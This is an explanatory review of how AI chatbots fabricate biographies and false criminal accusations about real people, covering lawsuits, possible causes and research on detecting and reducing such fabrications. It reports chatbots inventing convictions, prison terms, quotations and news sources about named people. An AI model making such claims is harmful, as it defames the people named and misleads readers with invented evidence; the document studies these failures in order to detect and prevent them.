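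Volokh ran a more revealing test on a single person. As he describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he asked ChatGPT-3.5 what a man he calls R.R. was accused of. The question was reasonable, since Volokh and a co-author had publicly accused R.R. of arranging fraudulent court orders to hide criticism of his clients. ChatGPT described this accusation roughly correctly, but then continued the story:

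- R.R. had pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.
- He had received three years' probation and a fine, which ChatGPT later put at $50,000.
- When Volokh asked for a source, the plea moved to 2018 and ChatGPT added a count of identity theft.
- It then produced quotations from Reuters, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*.

Volokh could find neither the quotations nor any prosecution. This is better evidence for a crime template than Turley's case, because the original accusation was real and ChatGPT added the stages that usually follow an accusation in the news. The wording of the question may have mattered too. A colleague who entered only R.R.'s name got no guilty plea. Volokh did get a guilty plea that way, but he withdrew the result because his earlier questions might have influenced it.

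A question about a lawsuit can have a similar effect. In the National Constitution Center's *AI and Free Speech*, Volokh explains that Fred Riehl, who writes about gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a real federal case in Washington state. The case was between the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and the state's attorney general. ChatGPT wrote that the foundation had sued Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters had no part in the case and had never worked for the foundation.

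Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, suggests in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that the training text linked Walters with the foundation because both promote gun rights. That could explain why ChatGPT used his name. The rest of the fabrication resembles a summary of a legal complaint, which must include a defendant and an accusation.

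### When the reporter becomes the culprit

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German town of Tübingen for decades. In 2024, he entered his name and town into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented his articles. It described him as a 54-year-old man charged with abusing children and gave his address and telephone number. In a television report on the video platform alugha, Bernklau reads out another answer that describes him as a 37-year-old drug addict who escaped from custody and took hostages.

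According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions were based on defendants in trials that Bernklau had reported on. The two ages fit that explanation. Many of the details may therefore be true of other people, and Copilot's main invention was Bernklau's role. The answers resemble the first lines of a court report, which give the defendant's age, town and alleged offence, but with the reporter's name in place of the defendant's.

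Thorne argues that Bernklau's name mostly appears near words about the crimes he covered. This explains why the answers are about crime, but not why they describe him as the criminal. The reason may be that court reports are almost entirely about defendants, while the reporter appears only in the byline. If a model connects a name with a trial but hasn't retained the person's role, "defendant" would usually be the correct guess. Knowledge overshadowing, in which a more common association displaces the correct one, could have the same result even if the model had stored his profession.

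Copilot also searches the web, so it may have misread Bernklau's articles after retrieving them. Its citations don't show whether it did. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reported that they included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only one of the linked videos was Bernklau's.

Something similar happened to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had been chief financial officer of a subsidiary of Australia's central bank when he discovered that the subsidiary was bribing foreign officials, and he exposed the scheme. But when people asked ChatGPT about his role in the scandal, it replied that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison, as Sands reported in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (2023). Hood told The Courier, in *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood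 drops lawsuit against tech giant*, that whole paragraphs of ChatGPT's output had the right names, dates and places, followed by the false claim that he had spent 30 months in jail.

ChatGPT evidently had a good deal of information about the scandal, so it didn't invent this biography from a name alone. It got one detail wrong, Hood's role, and the conviction and jail term followed from that. News reports about bribery name many more suspects than whistleblowers, so "suspect" is the more typical role for someone named in them. The same reversal may explain why several of the academics on Palacios-González's lists had published on sexual ethics.

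### Other people's crimes

Some accusations are true of someone else. In 2023, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine Bing, which used ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing's results included the claim that the technologist had received 18 years in prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A model can make this error by confusing two people with similar names, without following a template for stories about crime.

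James Keene's case is less clear. Keene is an American author and television producer who went from prison to working for the FBI, a story that the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises. He is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has yet found to be true. He alleges that in May 2025 an Overview said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", and that another said the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He also alleges that Google answered a search about his net worth by describing him as a criminal and not a celebrity.

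Plenty of text about Keene was available, much of it about crime, so the Overview could draw on that instead of inventing details about his life. In *Black Bird*, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession. Google's system may have used text about both men and attributed one man's criminal sentence to the other. If so, it misinterpreted the text, perhaps by reversing their roles.

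Some of the later statements he complains about look more like schema-consistent details. He alleges that in 2026, Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and said he had been sentenced for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. Many people associate drug dealers with guns, and a model might make the same association. But the Overview may also have repeated a claim from a web page. Someone would need to see the pages that Google's system retrieved to decide between these explanations.

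Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google too. In his *Complaint* (2025), he alleges that people who asked its AI about him received an "outrageously false" biography. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge, Adams (2026), lists the 22 statements at issue and dates them to between August and October 2025. By the judge's account, nine accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct and four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others gave him a fictitious ex-wife, a conviction for assault in 2001, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Several resemble a background check, including one with the conclusion that he posed an unacceptable risk to children. Starbuck alleges that the AI also invented its sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Although all 22 are from 2025, Google's spokesman said the suit mostly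 concerned errors by its older chatbot Bard that it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

The claims about the Capitol could come from a stereotype of conservative activists, or Google's AI may have misread news reports about Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Meta chatbot had made the same false claim, which might suggest that the two companies' models share the stereotype. But Starbuck sued Meta about four months before the first of the statements from Google, and news reports about that lawsuit had already mentioned him in connection with the riot. The list of statements also omits the questions that produced them, and some of those questions could have presupposed wrongdoing.

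### The legal position in late 2026

Courts have not settled whether AI companies are liable for such statements. In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed Walters' claim against OpenAI before trial. According to Adams, the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and on the lack of evidence that anyone at the company could have known the output would probably be false. On 24 July 2026, Adams allowed Starbuck's suit to proceed in Delaware. She had to assume that his allegations were true and decided only that he might be able to prove his case, leaving Google's disclaimers and the question of malice for later. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's suit proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. A German court went further in 2026 and held Google responsible for false statements in AI Overviews about two Munich publishers, according to ASIS International's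 *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). According to noyb, Holmen's complaint was still pending in November 2026, and the Irish data protection authority was now handling it. The cost kept Hood from going to court, and the German authorities rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because they could identify no human author.

### Why the cases can't show how common this is

People rarely publicise a false but harmless biography. Suppose chatbots invent a million biographies, of which 1,000 accuse someone of a crime. If one in ten of the accused goes to the press or a lawyer, but only one in 10,000 of the others does, about 100 cases of each kind will become known. About half of the known cases will then accuse someone of a crime, although only one in 1,000 of the invented biographies does.

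When a journalist later asked ChatGPT about Holmen, it first found no information, then described him as "a Norwegian musician and songwriter" and named an album, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). ChatGPT could search the web by then, so it may have confused him with a real musician. Whether it did that or invented the details, the answer would have been unlikely to lead to a complaint.

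False accusations can also be undercounted, because an employer who reads one may never mention it to the applicant. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often they occur, because most people could not afford to sue. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh counted two new suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States.

When Volokh asked GPT-4 for at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of its six examples seemed entirely invented. But that figure comes from one answer by a 2023 model to a question that asked for wrongdoing, so it is weak evidence of how often a neutral question such as Holmen's leads to a false accusation.

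Repeating the original questions wouldn't give a reliable figure, because the companies have changed the answers. OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's account of Hood, and Microsoft gave Copilot a prepared reply about Bernklau. ChatGPT later stopped responding when users asked about Turley, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports.

### What would show that a crime template is at work?

The test proposed for fabricated biographies, which uses invented names and volunteers, would work here too. Researchers would ask about each person in a new conversation, with questions that presuppose progressively more: "Who is this person?", "Why was this person in the news?" and "What was this person accused of?" They would count every answer, including the harmless ones. If only the last question led to accusations, the prompt would be the main cause. If the first question also led to them, crime would be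 one of the details the model supplies by default about private people.

The details should then follow the conventions of local crime reporting. For example, the model should give someone with a Norwegian name a criminal sentence typical of Norway, and someone with an American name American charges and a plea agreement. The researchers would also need to search news archives for each invented crime, since a close match would suggest that the model had confused the person with a real offender.

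Researchers could get more direct evidence by changing the training data. They could train two small models on the same text, but remove the crime reports from one model's copy. If that model still invented biographies but no longer accused anyone, the reports would be the cause of the accusations. Researchers could also vary the proportion of private people in the text who appear as suspects. If the explanation suggested for Holmen's case is right, the rate of false accusations should rise and fall with that proportion, whatever the real crime rate.

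Role reversal, in which a model mistakes a writer for someone they write about, needs a separate test because it may have nothing to do with crime. Researchers could include articles by invented journalists in the training text, with some journalists covering only trials and others only football. If the model later described the court reporters as criminals and the football reporters as players, it would be confusing writers with their subjects in general, and people would just be complaining about the cases that involve crime.

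## Can a typical-looking fabrication be detected?

A false detail is easiest to catch if the model gives a different one each time it is asked, and hardest if the person's name or the type of text leads it to keep giving the same one. There may be no source to check for a person who is rarely written about, so researchers have looked for signs of fabrication in the model itself, such as answers that vary, unusual activations, or answers that barely depend on the person's name.

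### Asking the same question many times

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model will repeat facts it learned in training but contradict itself about facts it invents. In their example, a model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but spreads its probability over many occupations after "John Smith is a".

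The researchers had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about someone, then 20 more with some randomness. In the most accurate version of the method, ChatGPT compared each sentence of the first passage with each of the other 20. A sentence's score is roughly the share of those 20 passages that don't support it, so if 18 don't, it scores 0.9.

Annotators checked 1,908 sentences from 238 passages and found that 73% were at least partly wrong, so random flags would be right 73% of the time. SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 93% of the time, averaged over all possible thresholds, and flags based on GPT-3's own word probabilities were right 83 to 88% of the time. Completely wrong sentences were harder to find in passages that also contained some truth. In those passages, SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 53% of the time, compared with 30% for random flags.

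Manakul and colleagues chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones, so these figures don't cover the people for whom fabrication is most likely.

Comparing answers is difficult because a model can express the same fact in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sorting answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy of a question *x* is

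SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls into group *c*. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace them. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai form three groups of one, which gives ln 3, or 1.1 nats. Three identical birthdays would have given zero.

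Farquhar and colleagues tested detection on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. A model wrote six questions that each claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy of these answers, with the original claim included. Generating each biography again would not have worked, because a new version might discuss someone's family where the old one discussed their job.

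This separated right from wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. On general knowledge, science and mathematics questions, with other models, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives. (AUC is the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen wrong answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

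Farquhar and colleagues target "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues also use the word for wrong answers that stay the same. If a model always gives an obscure man the same wrong nationality, that is a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' sense, and semantic entropy isn't designed to catch it.

### Why a typical answer hardly varies

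Suppose a model has stored nothing about a man with a typical Italian name. Its answers might be distributed like this:

| Slot | Invented answers | Chance that two answers agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 95% Italian, 5% French | 90.5% | 0.20 nats |
| Occupation | 40% footballer, 30% politician, 20% musician, 10% scientist | 30% | 1.28 nats |
| Birthday | 365 equally likely dates | 0.3% | 5.90 nats |

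If a model gives the same invented nationality for a little-known person 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten out of ten samples will give that nationality (0.95¹⁰). When they do, the measured entropy is zero, as it would be for someone the model knows well. Ten invented birthdays will almost never agree. Repeated sampling should therefore expose most invented dates but miss many invented nationalities.

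Most of those nationalities will be right, so failing to flag them often does no harm. But the wrong ones belong to people who don't fit the pattern, such as Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. A detector that relies on agreement would accept "Italian" for him.

There is good evidence that models can give consistent answers about people they know nothing about. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) put computer-generated names into differently worded versions of sentences such as "[name] was born in". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five versions. For each of three older models, they collected more than 8,000 confident answers that they traced to a superficial cue, such as the form of the name. They were searching for such cases, so the number doesn't show how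 common they are. A place in the top three is also a lenient standard.

The same cues can also produce correct answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such cues.

It is less clear how much this matters in real biographies. Yeh and colleagues used several scores based on word probabilities to look for false details in ChatGPT's biographies. Of these, SAR, which gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning, raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most false details, especially among named entities such as people and places. The researchers sorted the errors by type of word and position in the sentence. Testing the prediction about slots would also require sorting them by how easily an outsider could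 guess the answer.

### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that don't vary. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested detectors on four models, using trivia and school science questions. These are the ranges of AUC across models and question sets:

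| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to miss these errors, because the researchers selected errors whose samples all agreed. It can even do worse than chance, since correct answers sometimes vary a little. Probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because it means these errors look more like correct answers inside the model too.

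In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on sampling would therefore miss a greater share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause. Some of the errors may be typical guesses, but we can't tell how many from trivia questions.

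Using a second model helps because different models rarely make the same self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. This may be partly because the larger Llama model knew more of the answers. The low overlap also fits the finding that models tend to invent the same kind of detail but not the same specific one. But guesses based on a name could be an exception. Two models that have never read about Ceccaldi would probably both call him Italian, so the second would seem to confirm the first.

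### Detectors notice doubt more than confident error

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, published between 2021 and 2025, using their three types of wrong answer. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. This is how often they missed each type, on average:

| Type of wrong answer | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
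|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% |
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

The detectors caught expressed uncertainty most often, but readers can easily notice a phrase like "I'm not sure" themselves. A detector can therefore score well overall by flagging answers that already contain a warning. Of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination and answered a survey, 23 said that expressed uncertainty and fabrication should be kept separate, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

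Few confabulations remained when the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", but the detectors missed half of them. These errors are the most worrying because the model gave a confident answer even though it could have declined.

Methods differ widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The averages also measure only missed errors, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a perfect score.

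Kim and colleagues found that methods that look for doubt in the wording did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations. Among the uncertainty methods, those that use the model's internal activations did best on confabulations. We would expect this for typical fabrications, because the biography sounds confident and its details may not vary, but the activations can still differ between a familiar and an unfamiliar name. However, the study did not test biographies.

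### Flagging details as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. For each token, the simplest probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the token's hidden state in a late layer, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the token belongs to a hallucinated detail. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, since the error may lie in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

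Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels by searching the web for each detail, and some of the labels are wrong. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A more elaborate probe, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90. When the threshold was set to flag 10% of correct details, the more elaborate probe flagged 72% of the false ones, while semantic entropy flagged 39%.

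Whether 70% is enough depends on who the biography is about. Take ChatGPT's FActScore results for the best-documented and the rarest people, with 35 details per biography. Suppose a probe catches 70% of the false details and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

| Subject | True details | False details | Details left unflagged | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 28 | 7 | about 27 | about 2 (8%) |
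| Rarely documented | 6 | 29 | about 14 | about 9 (62%) |

With the same probe, the unflagged claims are fairly reliable in the first biography but mostly false in the second. A reader who trusted them would be badly misled about the obscure person. The second biography has so many flags that it would be safer to discard all of it.

The figures could be worse for obscure people, because the biographical prompts in the training data were about famous people. Obeso and colleagues also labeled a detail as hallucinated if the web search found too little information to decide. That is reasonable for a celebrity, but a village doctor's true place of work may not appear on any website, so these labels would train a probe to treat it as false.

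The method focuses on entities, but the researchers point out that many errors wrongly link real things instead of inventing new ones. Typical fabrications are often like this. For example, Olmo 3's notes included the false claim that Simon Willison had co-founded Cohere, which is a real company. The labels included some errors of this kind, such as a false statement about where someone lived, but the method doesn't target them.

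A probe can also check text that another model wrote, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. People could therefore use an open model to check a biography from a closed one. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because those models contain more facts. If so, a probe might flag both true and false details about the village doctor, since the model processing the biography would have no information about him either.

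Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions on SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, its remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant that about half of the correct answers were lost. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

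### Disturbing the name

Disrupting how a model reads a person's name should change its predictions much more if it is recalling facts about that person than if it is only following a template. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector called SHINE based on this idea.

SHINE adds random noise to the numbers that represent the name and other key terms in the prompt. It measures how much this changes the model's predictions for each word of the answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a first experiment with 36 answers, the average change was 0.92 for correct answers about real things and 0.21 for answers about invented ones. Answers that contradicted what the model had learned changed the most, by 1.36, so SHINE uses a further step to separate them from correct ones.

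To create fake biographies, the researchers took names that a model seemed to have no information about and gave each person a job that wasn't theirs. For example, they asked Llama 2 for a biography of "the documentary filmmaker Carolina Portesi Peroni". The resulting biography described a Brazilian director of award-winning films about social justice, human rights and the environment, details that would fit many documentary filmmakers.

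In each cell below, the first figure is the share of fake biographies the method caught, and the second is the share of true biographies it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 95% / 18% | 99% / 20% | 98% / 11% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% / 15% | 98% / 26% | 92% / 22% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 51% / 18% | 63% / 13% | 16% / 6% |
| Probability of the text | 0% / 11% | 6% / 25% | 6% / 6% |

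In the last row, the fake biographies were, if anything, more predictable for the two Llama models than the true ones. This could be because the fake ones closely followed a familiar template, but the true ones may also have been worded less naturally, because the models composed them from lists of verified facts.

Semantic entropy did well in this test, although we would expect it to miss typical answers. A whole biography contains many details, and a few that vary, such as dates or film titles, may be enough to reveal the fabrication. The test therefore doesn't show whether semantic entropy would catch a single typical detail.

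SHINE can also catch consistent errors. When asked which top-ranked tennis player was Melanie Molitor's daughter, Llama 2 answered "Serena Williams" all ten times. The correct answer is Martina Hingis. All the other methods missed the error, but SHINE flagged it because disturbing the question barely changed the model's predictions.

These results probably overstate how well SHINE would work in ordinary use. The well-known people kept their real jobs while the unknown ones got false jobs, so a mismatch between name and job could have helped SHINE. Lee and colleagues also chose SHINE's thresholds using half of the same collection of biographies. And SHINE needs access to the inside of the model, which companies rarely give.

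### Replacing the name with a placeholder

The template hypothesis suggests a simpler check that doesn't disturb the model's internal numbers. You could compare the probability of an answer given the person's name with its probability given a placeholder:

score = ln [ P(answer | name) / P(answer | placeholder) ]

If a model gives "politician" a probability of 0.30 for the named person and 0.28 for the placeholder, the score is 0.07 nats. The name barely changes the probability, so the answer is probably a guess. If the model gives "botanist" 0.97 for the named person and 0.02 for the placeholder, the score is 3.9 nats, and the model evidently associates something with that name.

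No one appears to have published a test of this comparison as a detector of fabricated biographies, so we can only infer how well it would work. SHINE is the most similar method. If you average the score over all possible answers, weighted by their probability given the name, you get the Kullback–Leibler divergence that SHINE uses, except that SHINE uses noise where this comparison uses a placeholder. Saynova and colleagues similarly replaced the name with a generic word, but only to sort a model's predictions by their likely source.

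Another of their experiments provides some indirect support. They stopped GPT-2 XL from passing information from the name to the end of the sentence. The probability of the model's answer fell by about 80% when it had been recalling a fact, but hardly fell when the answer had come from a superficial cue.

The score depends on the placeholder. If you replace an Italian name with "this person", the probability of "Italian" might fall from 0.95 to 0.03. The score would be 3.5 nats, even if the model had only guessed from the sound of the name. It is better to substitute several invented names of the same origin and sex and average the resulting probabilities. SHINE may have the same weakness, because noise hides both who the person is and what kind of name they have.

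With matched invented names, the scores might look like this:

| Answer | Given the name | Given matched names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Italian", guessed | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 nats |
| "Italian", recalled | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 nats |
| "French", recalled despite an Italian-sounding name | 0.90 | 0.04 | 3.1 nats |

The comparison can't reliably separate the first two cases. When a typical answer has a probability of 0.94 to begin with, even perfect knowledge could raise the score to only 0.06. A low score therefore shows only that the model could have given the answer without knowing anything about the person, and the answer may still be true. The comparison is still more useful than sampling, which would make the guessed "Italian" look reliable. But the comparison would also flag many true details about people with typical lives.

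Combining the scores from several slots might reduce this problem. If the model's answers about a man's birthday, employer and university all have scores near zero, it has probably stored little about him, which also casts doubt on its answer about his nationality. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a model can store one fact about a person without storing the others.

A more serious problem is overconfidence, which Zucchet and colleagues found when they tested small models on people who weren't in the training data. Suppose a model gives such a person's birthplace as Turin with probability 0.40, while the average for matched names is 0.01. The score is 3.7 nats, almost as high as for the botanist, although the model has stored nothing about this person. Sampling may not reveal the error either, because a model that strongly favours one answer will often repeat it.

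To find out how often this happens, researchers could first calculate the score for several hundred invented names, comparing each with the others. A score of 3.7 nats for some city would be weak evidence of knowledge about a real person if one in ten invented names reached it, and much stronger evidence if only one in a thousand did.

Even then, a high score would show only that the model associates the answer with the name. Confusion with a famous namesake, or a mistake repeated on many websites, could produce a high score too.

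## Which changes to training reduce these fabrications?

Training can make a model invent much less, mainly by teaching it to leave out details it has no basis for. The most successful methods reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones and score "I don't know" in between. However, researchers have tested these methods mostly on short questions and well-known people. Penalising errors also does little to discourage a typical guess that is usually right.

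### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

In fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce example answers, some of which will concern things the model learned nothing about in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that these unfamiliar examples largely determine how the model later responds to other unfamiliar questions.

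If a model has already stored a fact, fine-tuning can build on the link between the question and the answer. If it hasn't, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer in example *i*, and L is the loss. P is the same for every question, no matter whom it is about. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. This is the no-knowledge baseline again, but calculated from a much smaller set of texts, which developers can choose.

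The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For unfamiliar questions, the training answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one version and were always B or C in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even split across all four letters, and the second model's towards an even split between B and C.

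They then fine-tuned three models on trivia questions:

| Target answers in fine-tuning | Responses as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| the true answer to every question | more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | more "I don't know" |
| as many "I don't know" answers, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | no change in how often it said "I don't know" |

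Examples of abstention teach a model when to abstain only if they are about things that model doesn't know, so a set made for one model may not suit another.

A model fine-tuned on complete biographies of people it has barely read about should learn to write complete biographies of other people it knows little about. Kang and colleagues illustrate this idea with a diagram in which a model trained on biographies that omit unfamiliar details writes shorter, more accurate ones, but their experiment with biographies did not test the idea.

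### Penalising false facts in biographies

Writing thousands of example biographies that include only what a model knows would be expensive. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, scoring biographies that the model wrote itself. They added 2 points for every correct fact and subtracted 3 for every false one, so adding a detail raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. Guessing an occupation with a 40% chance of being right lowers the score by one point on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3).

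Checking every fact against Wikipedia during training would have been too slow, so a second model, called a reward model, was trained to predict the scores that this checking would give. But some claims are unfamiliar to the reward model too. If the unfamiliar claims in its training data mostly had high scores, it will give high scores to other unfamiliar claims, including false ones.

One study compared two reward models. The standard one was trained on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that the reward model had no way to verify. The "conservative" one was trained on biographies written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama 2 7B and the conservative reward model had the same gaps in knowledge, so claims in these biographies that were unfamiliar to the reward model were usually false and had low scores.

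| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| plus reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative scores gave at least as many true facts as the one that was only fine-tuned, and far fewer false ones, however unfamiliar the subject was. For example, when asked for the plot of *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy, a premise that would fit many children's stories. The model trained with the conservative scores said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

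This is good evidence that a model can learn to say less when it has less information. But more than a third of the facts in the best biographies were still false, and the biographies came from a data set built on Wikipedia.

### Can developers just add the missing people?

Teaching a model the missing facts in fine-tuning can make its other answers worse, although it seems a more direct solution. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave it in 170 attempts. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave wrong answers such as "film director", "actor" and "musician", but it occasionally gave the correct one, "journalist", so this fact counted as weakly known.

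The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, after five to ten passes through the examples, the unknown facts had almost no effect. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. When every example was an unknown fact, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had always recalled correctly, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

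Across all their experiments, this formula predicted accuracy on the test questions well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

*k* is the share of training examples that were known facts the model had learned, and *u* is the share that were unknown facts it had learned. Learning a known fact raised accuracy about as much as learning an unknown one lowered it. The experiment used accuracy as a stand-in for fabrication because the models weren't given the option of declining to answer.

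Zucchet and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned their small models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had stored about the original people but learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. The attention patterns that find a name remained stable, so the researchers attribute the damage to the MLP layers, where the new facts seem to overwrite old ones.

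Learning new facts may also affect a model's answers about other people. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that after a model learns new facts, it assigns more probability to the answers they contain, even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned that one village doctor studied in Padua might then answer "Padua" when asked where other doctors studied.

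Extra training on a subject can increase or reduce fabrication. *PhantomBench* compared three specialised models with general models on invented terms from the specialised models' fields. The legal model SaulLM supplied information roughly 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model. The rate also rose in BioMistral, a medical model, from 67% to 76%, but MedGemma's was 47%, compared with 90% for its general counterpart.

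### Preferring the more accurate biography

Developers can also train a model to prefer the more accurate of two biographies it wrote. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this for 355 well-known people, using 296 for training and the rest for testing. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person, scored them for accuracy, and paired them. They then trained the model to make the higher-scoring biography in each pair more probable relative to the other.

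One method scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, as in FActScore. The other method needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a language model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

| Llama 2 7B | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned on example biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 |
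| official chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| trained on Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| trained on agreement scores | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Human fact-checkers confirmed that training with Wikipedia-based scores made the older Llama 1 more accurate. They rated 85% of its claims correct after the training, up from 58% before.

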